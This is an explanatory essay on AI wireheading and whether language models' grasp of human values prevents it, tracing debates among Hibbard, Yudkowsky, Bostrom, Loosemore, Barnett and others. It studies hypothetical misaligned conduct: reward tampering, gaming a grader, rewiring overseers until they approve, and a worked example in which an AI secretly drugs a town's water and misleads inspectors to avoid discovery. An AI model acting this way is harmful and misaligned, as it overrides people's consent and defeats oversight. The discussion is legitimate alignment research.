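# Does a language model's knowledge of human values rule out wireheading by AI?

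## The happiness maximizer, wireheading and language models

In writing about artificial intelligence, wireheading means producing pleasure in people directly, with drugs or brain stimulation, instead of giving them what they want from life. The word comes from science fiction of the late 1960s, which drew on laboratory research. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain works as a reward in itself, and by the 1960s researchers had produced the effect in people. The worry about AI involves a happiness maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to produce as much human happiness as possible, by some measure. If electrodes raised that measure more than friends, work and children do, such a machine would choose electrodes for everyone, including people who hadn't asked for them.

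For a long time this was a story about machines that nobody knew how to build. Then developers built large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. When asked whether an AI should stimulate everybody's brain into permanent bliss, such a model answers no and gives sensible reasons. Some people conclude from this that the old worry no longer applies. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the worry was, and people often repeat cruder versions of it than the originals.

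### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

The argument began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who wanted super-intelligent machines to love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he sketched how to build them. He distrusted fixed rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because rules are ambiguous and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn from built-in values such as the avoidance of pain, so he proposed to build a value into the machine. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recognizer into a far more capable machine, which would receive positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were not. The capable machine would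 also learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions would count towards its reward. Hibbard himself recognized one problem, that a machine maximizing average happiness might be rewarded when unhappy people died.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, objected that the recognizer would also be satisfied by "euphoride", an imagined happiness drug, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard reproduced their mailing-list exchange in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He answered that any mind worth calling intelligent would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him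 to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard was already claiming, twenty years before chatbots, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know better than to pursue happiness in these ways.

The example soon changed from mannequins to smiling faces. Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI trained on "making humans smile" might end up with a goal that it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He used the example to criticize Hibbard by name in a draft book chapter. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the example was contradictory, because it required an AI that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a human face.

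Yudkowsky spent most of *Magical Categories* (2008) explaining why he thought this argument fails. A learner that can easily tell two things apart may still not sort them the way someone else wants, because the things themselves don't determine how they should be sorted. Suppose the training pictures contain three human smiles marked as good, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as bad. The rule "human smiles" fits every label, but so does "human smiles and molecular smiley faces", since no molecular smiley face appeared in training. The number of rules that fit is enormous, since a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, and those forms can be divided into good and bad in 2^(2^65,536) ways. The learner's own bias toward some rules over others determines which one it learns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a possibly apocryphal story about an army neural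 network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to spot cloudy days, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days.

He then added a second, independent objection. It assumes that the machine has exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile, which excludes smileys and mannequins. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong, it can take a face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. The machine is not mistaken about what a smile is, but nobody wanted smiles for their own sake.

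Hibbard's reply to the sorting problem in *Two draft papers* (2006) was better than is usually acknowledged. He argued that people agree closely enough about most categories to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to sort as they do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Present-day models support his view of the power of learning, since they sort ordinary human concepts much as people do. But his argument depends heavily on the condition that the AI is reinforced for agreeing with humans. Yudkowsky's *Two draft papers* message (2006) described the difficulty differently, saying that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it that code to check against the programmers' intentions.

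Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different mistake. His AI would have raised its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face charge was wrong, and now also moot. The concession matters more for wireheading than that charge does, because this AI would correctly recognize people and their satisfaction and would still modify the people.

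### Bostrom's electrodes

The best-known cases come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls them perverse instantiation, meaning that an AI achieves the goal its programmers gave it in a way that defeats what they intended. John Danaher describes a series of these cases in a discussion of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent smiles. The programmers then rule out direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmers ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers and leaves them running in what Bostrom calls a "bliss loop".

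On Bostrom's account, the programmers miss these routes because human habits of thought filter them out before anyone considers them. A machine without those filters might find paralysis more efficient than jokes. Bostrom also thought the programmers could not write down the proper goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes him as saying that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and that any definition would have to be built from mathematical operators and memory addresses. This difficulty has eased, because engineers can now refer to happiness in English and a trained network will connect the word to roughly what people mean by it. But even an AI with a good definition of happiness might use the electrodes, since a person in a bliss loop may be happy in an ordinary sense of the word.

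### What a wish leaves out

A story with no AI in it gives the fullest explanation in this literature of why a goal as decent as happiness can go so wrong. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so you give it her photograph and set it to favor futures in which she is further from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the center, which satisfies the request.

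If the user forbids explosions, his mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from any future in which the user presses it, but in the story a burning beam crushes him before he can. A rule against outcomes that make people complain therefore also favors outcomes in which they are unable to complain.

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer doesn't need a list of exceptions, because they care about the mother's life, her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and would never consider a plan that ruined them. The pump searches all possible outcomes but evaluates them by a single criterion.

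A toy calculation shows how happiness can play the role of distance. Suppose a society divides nine units of effort among pleasure, freedom and truth, and the worth of the result is the three amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A machine that counts only pleasure puts all nine units there, which gives 9 × 0 × 0 = 0. The mistake hardly shows when the machine has little power, since adding a little pleasure to a miserable life usually improves it. The loss occurs only because the amounts are multiplied. If they were added, nine units of pleasure would be worth as much as any other mix. The argument therefore depends on the claim that some of what people value can't be replaced by more of something else. Yudkowsky plainly believes this, but a strict hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, would not, and would need a different objection to the electrodes.

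In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay because readers had begun citing it as a failed prediction that machines would never understand human values. He wrote that the complexity of value bears on what it takes to get a superintelligence to want the right thing, not on what it could predict or understand.

### Wireheading, reward tampering and chosen bliss

Bostrom's electrode example is a case of naive wireheading. The machine implants the electrodes because its goal specifies happiness and includes nothing about whether people object. People often call two other things wireheading too.

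One is reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward. Bostrom uses "wireheading" for this, and the IEET reading quotes his example of an AI that seizes its reward circuit and clamps the signal at maximum. In 2004, Yudkowsky described a similar case alongside the smiley faces, in which an AI that works for presses of a reward button then fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing total reward. Nobody in these examples becomes happy, and people suffer only because the machine takes the matter and energy they depend on. Knowledge of human attitudes to bliss has little bearing on whether a system tampers with its reward.

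The other is bliss that people freely choose. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, a device that simulates any experience a person wants, and philosophers and survey researchers have since asked who would plug in. Someone who understands the offer and accepts it may be making a mistake, but no machine has overridden their choice. The worry about AI concerns bliss forced on people without their consent. The two are sometimes hard to separate, because Hibbard's 2012 machine, which remakes people until they are easy to satisfy, could presumably get their consent afterwards.

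### How a language model is made

None of these authors described a system trained on millions of books before it was given a task. A language model's training begins with pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of human text and split it into words or parts of words. A network with billions of adjustable numbers takes a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the piece that did come next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of pieces.

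The training procedure makes no reference to values, but knowing how people react to things helps a model predict text. In a story, for example, a surgeon might promise a woman that after one operation she will never be unhappy again. Grammar and word frequencies help predict the next sentence, but a better guess requires some grasp of how people respond to such an offer. The woman will probably want to know the catch, and she may think of her children. A character in despair might accept where her sister would be appalled. Novels, advice columns, court judgments and comment sections are full of people liking things and refusing them, and a network that has learned these patterns is penalized less than one that hasn't. But the knowledge covers all kinds of people, so a pretrained model can continue a cult leader's sermon on compulsory bliss as readily as the reply of someone trying to escape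 it.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers so that it produces more like them. They also collect ratings, often by asking people which of two answers is better, and commonly train a second model to predict those ratings. The first model then generates answers, and training reinforces whatever earns a high predicted rating. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The rating stage resembles Hibbard's 2001 plan, in which one machine learns to recognize signs of human approval and its outputs then serve as another machine's reward. The main difference is that both models now usually start with what they learned about people in pretraining.

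### Knowing, caring and acting

The Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) described alignment researchers as believing that machines' inability to discern what people want is an existential risk. A machine that could discern it would remove that risk, but not the one Bostrom described, because he had already allowed that his AI might understand its makers perfectly well.

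Whether the system knows that people object is a question about prediction. Researchers can test this by describing scenarios to the system, especially unfamiliar ones, and comparing its predictions with what people say.

A system can care about human objections without having feelings, in the sense that a predicted objection counts against a plan in whatever process selects the system's actions. Yudkowsky, in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), used David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to separate this kind of caring from knowledge, since an agent's goals contain information that its picture of the world does not. For any mind that ranks a flourishing civilization above a universe of paperclips, one can describe another with the same beliefs and the ranking reversed. This shows that such a mind is possible in principle, but not how often training would produce one, which is most of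 what matters for language models.

A model that understands human values may still not act on them. A smoker can know that smoking kills, care a great deal about that, and still smoke. Similarly, a model might give people's objections proper weight when someone asks about wireheading them with electrodes, but fail to do so when the same choice comes up in the middle of a long task, in an unfamiliar form, with a reward for going ahead.

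When a chatbot refuses to endorse forced bliss, that is good evidence that it knows what people value, but much weaker evidence that it cares. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, so a system that considered human objections only because they affected its ratings would also have reason to refuse.

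## The view that models trained on human text already rule it out

The optimistic view is that a language model that objects to universal bliss learned the objection from people, and that developers can use what it learned when they decide what a more powerful system may do. On this view, the idea of a happiness maximizer comes from a time when engineers expected to write a machine's goal by hand, before the machine understood anything. Parts of the view are older than language models and began as claims about what intelligence is.

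### Loosemore's maverick nanny

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a list of questions and answers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a variant in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that such stories are logically incoherent.

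Loosemore saw a contradiction in supposing that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. If a person proposed putting humanity in bottles to make it happy, most of us would question their sanity. Loosemore thought it odd to call the same proposal superintelligent when it came from a machine.

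Loosemore also proposed adding "checking code" to the program, which would compare what the machine planned to do with what its programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had considered something like this and, by Loosemore's account, called it an extremely good idea, but then pointed out that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with people before acting would rewire them before checking. Loosemore thought the scenario requires a designer to rank efficiency above every other instruction, when the designer could just as easily rank it near the bottom.

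Loosemore blamed the scenarios on an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The nanny decides on the dopamine drip and treats that conclusion as beyond question, even when its programmers protest. But Loosemore argued that a machine that clever would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short for lack of resources. The nanny would therefore know that its reasoning can fail, yet act as if it couldn't. He wrote that the story holds together only if the nanny answers its programmers' complaint with "I don't care," which his opponents think it might do.

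He argued that the doctrine comes naturally to a machine that stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements and picks whatever action has the highest calculated utility. He contrasted this design with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, most of them meaningless alone, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Goals in such a system would also be spread across many elements, so context would matter a lot and one badly written line couldn't ruin everything. By his count, no explicit-statement system worked at human level, while about seven billion swarm systems did, since he counted each person as one.

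A present-day language model is much closer to the swarm. It contains no line reading "maximize happiness", and its response to a request depends on everything else in the conversation. But developers adjust it toward higher scores in post-training, so training still uses the single number that Loosemore wanted to demote.

### Dumb superintelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related criticism of Bostrom and of Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2021) replied in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that these thought experiments seem to assume a machine can be superintelligent "without any basic humanlike common sense" while keeping the speed and precision of a computer. She argued that human intelligence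 is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and a practical understanding of the world, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it can be separated from them.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports Mitchell's argument that a machine isn't truly intelligent unless it understands what we really mean by an incomplete instruction. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her opening statement from another Munk debate, in which she called the assumption that a superintelligent machine would misunderstand us the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The same essay credits Loosemore with coining the term in 2012 or earlier.

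Mitchell's argument only partly supports the case based on language models. She argues that a machine without common sense wouldn't be superintelligent, but optimists about language models also need to show that predicting text is enough to acquire common sense. She doesn't claim this. In 2021 she compared deep neural networks to a brain in a vat, doubted that they understood the data they processed, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to give machines common sense.

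### Petersen's ethical superintelligence

Petersen went further than either of them and argued that a superintelligence might tend to become ethical, whatever its makers told it to do. He began from Bostrom's own observation that the goals we care about are too complicated to program in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. A machine with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.

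Petersen argues that a machine can learn to revise its final goal by seeking coherence. The difficulty is that any reason for the revision seems to reveal a deeper goal the machine had all along, while a revision made for no reason isn't learning. Petersen's answer is that a reasoner can fill in a vague aim by fitting it together with its beliefs and other aims, as people do when they spend years working out what they really want. Scrooge, for example, comes to prefer good cheer to money, and we think he has improved and not merely changed.

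Petersen then argued that coherence reaches beyond the individual machine. Software can copy itself, split and swap memories, so a machine planning ahead can't draw a sharp line between its future self and a successor that carries on its goals. It also can't draw one between itself and the people who set it going. To work out what its goal is, it has to work out what they wanted, and a machine that considers why anybody wants paperclips will make useful ones. Those people are connected to other people, so the machine ends up fitting everyone's goals together, which Petersen thought was plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

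By the same reasoning, a machine given the goal "make people happy" would not wirehead them. Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude" until someone says what it is. A machine that had to work this out would look at what people mean by happiness and why they want it, and would learn that they don't want it produced by an electrode.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He also left out goals so simple that nobody has to learn them, such as, perhaps, an exact specification of a paperclip. For happiness, the obvious example would be the level of some chemical in the brain, and a machine with that goal would have no reason to work out what its makers meant.

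### Barnett on value specification

These arguments were all predictions about machines that did not yet exist. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting and risk, made a narrower argument about GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. People had been asking whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should become more hopeful, since GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions sensibly and behave decently. The usual answer was that MIRI had worried about whether an advanced AI would care about human values, and had never doubted that it would understand them.

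Barnett accepted that answer, but his claim was about a third problem, between understanding human values and caring about them. This problem, called value specification or value identification, is to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes by human standards, accurately enough that a machine could safely pursue high scores. Barnett later added a notice at the top of his essay asking readers, above all, not to think he was accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values.

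A function differs from understanding because engineers can query it, inspect it and connect it to another system. A machine might understand people perfectly and still lie when asked, or keep quiet, and its knowledge would then be useless to anyone trying to write a goal. Barnett thought MIRI's writers had plainly expected such a function to be hard to get, and he collected passages to show it. Nate Soares, then the institute's director, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a talk the following year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. MIRI's technical agenda described a system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps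 people to experiment on. The agenda said that writing down everything the system's operators intended would be implausible if not impossible.

Barnett read the MIRI slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care," the title line of an essay by Rob Bensinger, as a warning about a genie that is too obedient. Such a genie carries out the exact objective in its code and is indifferent only to what the programmers had in mind. People often take the slogan to mean instead that an AI would understand its instructions and disobey them. Bostrom's electrode machine fits Barnett's reading, because it pursues exactly the goal it was given, and that goal is bad. A better statement of the goal would prevent that failure, so progress on value specification counts directly against naive wireheading.

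Barnett thought GPT-4 was a large part of the better statement. When asked which outcomes were good and which were bad, it gave reasonable answers in ordinary English that anyone could read and check. He thought it was already approaching the fidelity of an average person, and he expected models that also handled images and other data to serve before long as an adequate "human value function". He didn't say that the problem was completely solved, and he said explicitly that none of this would make an AI care about maximizing such a function.

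Barnett argued that human-level judgment is a high enough standard, even for a machine that will reshape the world. He drew on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where Yudkowsky describes the information missing from a wish as the judgments that *you* would make, all contained in one finite human brain. If so, a model that makes those judgments about as well as you do supplies the missing information. Barnett challenged critics to name a kind of moral judgment that people could make and that models would still be unable to make a few years later.

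He also guessed that MIRI had expected more difficulty because its writers assumed machines would not understand ordinary language until just before they matched people at everything, which would be too late to help in writing the machines' goals. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* adds that many early writers feared an AI might improve itself suddenly and unpredictably, which would make it reckless to wait until the machine had learned about people before setting its goal. Deep networks have learned at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can stop training partway, when the model already knows a great deal about human values but is not yet dangerous, and use that knowledge to set its goal.

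### A goal in a few bits

In the discussion that followed, another participant summarized Barnett's position as a piece of code that queries GPT about what's good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate.

The point of the summary is length. Yudkowsky's safe wish, as large as an entire human morality, would contain an enormous amount of information. One measure of information is the bit, a single choice between yes and no. The sentence "ask the model what is good" has 26 characters and takes 208 bits at eight bits per character. The complexity hasn't vanished, because the network that answers may hold 100 billion adjustable numbers, or 1.6 trillion bits if each takes sixteen. But pretraining put that information there, and nobody had to write it by hand. The goal only has to point to it. (An equally short sentence could point to one company director's idea of what is good.)

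A defender can add that a language model inside a planning system can read what the planner reads and comment on each step. A human consultant on the telephone would be too slow to review every decision and wouldn't have the background to understand most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares were not persuaded that a short pointer settles much. They questioned whether the machine would care about the answer and whether the answer is good enough to optimize.

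### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the view draws on all of this and runs as follows.

1. Human writing records, in great quantity, that people reject forced bliss.
2. A system that predicts human writing well must represent this fact about people.
3. Developers can reach that representation by asking the system in plain language.
4. Developers can use the answers to choose plans, or to veto them, before a powerful system acts.
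5. Therefore a capable system built from such a model will not wirehead people naively.

The first premise is easy to support. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* describes a population kept content with a drug, and generations of schoolchildren have written essays on what is wrong with that society. Human text also includes memoirs of addiction, laws on consent to medical treatment, and a long philosophical argument about Nozick's experience machine. Some people have written that they would accept the machine, but very few of them think anyone should be forced into it.

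The second premise relies on pretraining, which penalizes a network for failing to predict how people react. Here, a network "represents" an attitude if something in it tracks the attitude well enough to predict its effects. The network needn't approve of the attitude or experience pleasure.

The third premise depends only on whether the model gives useful answers, whatever it really believes. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, called the prediction of human ethical judgments about everyday situations "basically a solved problem" in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* (2023). He gave GPT-4 a dilemma about a man who discovers that one friend is unknowingly dating another friend's wife. To stop the model from listing considerations on every side, he asked what a wise acquaintance named Cara would advise. GPT-4 answered that Cara would recommend telling the husband and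 not the boyfriend. Goertzel acknowledged that plenty of people would disagree, but he found the weighing of loyalty against honesty recognizably human. He then invented eighteen friends with different values and appetites for risk, and asked what each would say about a conflict between two imaginary AIs. The model gave them different answers that suited their characters.

Goertzel's evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he reported that preliminary experiments with colleagues showed agreement between the model and people in a large majority of cases. He expected models to do worse than people in situations very unlike anything in their training text, and he didn't know how easily someone could trick them. More systematic tests exist for bliss scenarios.

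An example illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose the manager of a nursing home asks an AI to make the residents happier, and the AI comes up with twenty plans, one of which is to put a mild euphoric in the evening tea. A language model judges whether the residents would object to each plan if they understood it. It flags the tea plan, and the system discards it. This is easier than choosing the best plan, because the model only has to recognize bad plans, not decide whether a garden would be better than a choir.

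The conclusion is limited to naive wireheading, which a working judge would prevent by making people's objections count.

### How developers use what models know

Developers already use this kind of knowledge to train models. Some write down how they want a model to behave and have models judge answers by that text. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model first answers a request, then criticizes its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers to the same request better fits the principle, and developers use its choices in place of human ratings. A principle of a dozen words can guide this training only because the model applying it learned in pretraining what the words mean to people.

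In the nursing home, the judge examined every plan before anyone acted on it. Constitutional training uses the judge earlier, while the model is being trained, and developers hope that when nobody is grading the model, it will still behave in ways the judge would have rated highly. A company can also combine the two by training a model this way and then having a judge check its plans.

Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models have grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls this document a crucial part of training and says that it explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions. The constitution is written mainly for Claude and freely uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic uses these words because it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default", since human text plays such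 a large part in training. This reason is close to the second premise. Anthropic also says that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals.

Anthropic says that Claude should "avoid behaving sycophantically or fostering excessive engagement". It explains that too much agreement can please a person now and still harm their wellbeing in the long run. In the February 2025 version of its public Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". To follow either instruction, a model has to distinguish what pleases a person now from what is good for them. The happiness maximizer's goal contained no such distinction.

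OpenAI's argument for publishing its Model Spec is similar to Barnett's point about access. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that clear public expectations give more people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Outsiders can read the standard and compare the model's answers with it, which nobody could do with a value function hidden inside a network.

Other designs would connect the knowledge to behavior more directly. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* recommends giving an agent built on a language model its top-level goals in English, so that it uses everything it knows about the words to interpret them. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Steve Byrnes for a different kind of AI, in which a separate component called the critic assigns value to the system's thoughts. Developers would pause training, get the system to think about human flourishing,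 note which internal units become active, and set the critic to value that pattern. The system would then pursue the concept it had learned.

All of these methods depend on the fourth premise, which is the most important in the argument. It requires the model's judgments to govern what the system does during long tasks as well as when it answers direct questions, and to stay accurate when a capable planner is searching for whatever the model will score highly. The second premise is nearly as important. Although people have written a lot about drugs and electrodes, the model must have learned something general enough to also cover methods of producing bliss that nobody has yet imagined.

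## The view that knowing human values does not mean acting on them

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI could understand what its programmers meant and still not act on it. His example is an AI whose final goal is to make people happy. He thought it would more plausibly copy human minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one ecstatic minute forever than use electrodes, which he considered rather inefficient. To the objection that a superintelligence must know that nobody who asked to be happy meant this, he replied, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But the programmers gave it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of doing what they had in mind when they wrote the code. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group, condenses this answer with the example of an AI that is told to make people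 smile and pursues that goal even though it knows what you meant.

Bostrom called the general principle the orthogonality thesis, after the right angle between two axes on a graph. With some caveats, it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't address how likely they are, as with Yudkowsky's example of a mind that prefers paperclips to a flourishing civilization.

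### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote the best-known defense of this position, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", in 2013. It opens with a story to show that a genie can understand a wish perfectly well and have no goal of granting it in the sense the wisher meant. A man who wished for his values to be fulfilled now sits in ashes, and he overlooks this possibility. He reasons that a superintelligent genie would have been smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and that nobody built it to hate him, so he concludes that the disaster can't have happened.

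Bensinger's argument is mostly about timing. Programmers write a goal into what he calls the seed, an early program that later improves itself. At that stage the program doesn't understand human values, and the programmers understand them imperfectly. By the time the program is clever enough to understand them, the imperfect goal has already been steering its self-improvement. Some people hoped that the finished superintelligence could explain how to build it safely. Bensinger replied that the explanation would come too late, because the superintelligence would already have been built.

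Programmers would still have to specify goodness in code if they told a seed AI to drop its first goal and become good once it was intelligent enough to know what goodness is. Their description must be accurate enough for a simple program to aim at goodness, and any mistake in it stays in the goal. The AI could later work out exactly what they should have written and still have no reason to adopt it. MIRI's technical agenda, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), draws a parallel with humans, who didn't suddenly start to abhor contraceptives when they found out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

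Loosemore replied that Bensinger had misread him as arguing that a machine too dumb to understand friendliness is too dumb to be dangerous. He was objecting to the idea of a mind that reasons absurdly about happiness but brilliantly about everything else, and he thought his opponents had to show that such a mind could exist. That is a fair demand of anyone who thinks the machine misunderstands happiness, but Bostrom and Bensinger don't think it does. A small calculation shows how a machine can reason well about happiness and still choose something terrible.

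### Predicting and ranking

An agent of the kind they describe has two parts. Its world model M predicts the outcome M(p) of each plan p, and its objective U gives each predicted outcome a score. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score, U(M(p)). M can contain every fact about what people want, but those facts affect the choice only if U refers to them or if they change something else that U refers to.

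Suppose an AI runs a small town's public services and is considering three plans. It could help people with their ordinary problems, flatter them, or secretly put a euphoric drug in the water supply. The illustrative numbers below are the AI's predictions, from 0 to 100, of how happy people will be, how highly they will rate the AI, and how strongly they would endorse the plan if they knew all about it and had time to think.

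| Plan | Happiness | Approval rating | Endorsement on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Flattery | 65 | 90 | 30 |
| Covert bliss | 98 | 50 | 2 |

All three AIs have the same world model, so each knows how much the townspeople would hate the drug. The one that maximizes happiness still drugs the water, while the one that maximizes approval flatters people and the one that maximizes endorsement helps them. Secretly drugging the water gets only a middling approval rating because the townspeople don't know that the AI did anything.

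Suppose an earlier version of the model had put endorsement of covert bliss at 50, and further training corrected this to 2. The correction would greatly improve the model's knowledge of human values. The happiness maximizer would still drug the water, because its score doesn't depend on anything in the last column.

The correction does help the machine foresee that people who hate a plan will stop it if they find out. Suppose discovery would leave the town's happiness at 20. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the expected happiness from secretly drugging the water is 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 20 = 74.6, which is still higher than from flattery. If the chance rises above about 42 percent, flattery has the higher expected happiness, and the machine does not drug the water. It then has a reason to make discovery less likely, perhaps by misleading the water inspectors. An outside observer who saw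 that the AI could have drugged the town and didn't might well conclude that it cared about the people there.

### Beliefs that reality corrects

Barnett accepted that knowing and caring are different, and claimed only that GPT-4 had made a good objective much easier to write down. Several of the people he was criticizing replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thought the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences. He said that having them in the predictive part helps with this only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

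Barnett objected that this was a reply to a claim he had explicitly disowned. In a note he added to his essay, he wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him in the same way, and that he was now pessimistic about having a nuanced conversation on the subject.

Bensinger argued that predicting what humans value should be much easier for an AI to learn than acting on those values, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about biochemistry and economics too, so training that makes it more competent tends to correct its beliefs about people. Such training doesn't correct bad goals in the same way, because an AI that cares less about human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics.

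A commenter who posts as 1a3orn objected that in machine learning the developers decide which errors training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct just as it penalizes false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that developers train to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. If it ends up with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve that goal, it will make diamonds as diligently as the AI the developers wanted. Its behavior therefore gives training nothing to correct. 1a3orn was unconvinced, arguing that feedback gets more detailed as training goes on and that developers control all of it. In 1a3orn's view, a network acquires only the goals that its training reinforces.

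Bensinger also thought that a short pointer to GPT-4 proved little. An instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to a model that works inside the planner, but it does distinguish shortening the description of a goal from making a machine pursue it.

Barnett described how the second might work when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, pressed him for a design. A successor to GPT-4 would grade outcomes as good or bad, and developers would train an agent on the grades. They would also have to solve "inner alignment", which means getting the agent to pursue the goal its training was meant to teach. Barnett thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, though other problems would remain, including how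 people could supervise machines smarter than they are.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the agent might learn at least three goals. It might pursue whatever the grader scores highly, whatever the grader would score highly when working normally, or what is actually good for people. An agent with the first goal would tamper with the grader if it could. An agent with the second wouldn't, but if it found harmful text that the grader mistakenly gave top marks, it would start producing that text. Kokotajlo said that getting an agent to learn the right goal, and to keep it in unfamiliar situations, sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

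In 2024 Yudkowsky objected to Barnett's description of connecting a value function directly to an AI. He said nobody can do that, because something physical has to do the evaluating. If a person evaluates the AI by pressing a button, the AI may discover that giving the person drugs also gets the button pressed. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors would stay in control. He argued that evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that developers can use AI tools that have no goals of their own to help check answers.

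### Values as people state them

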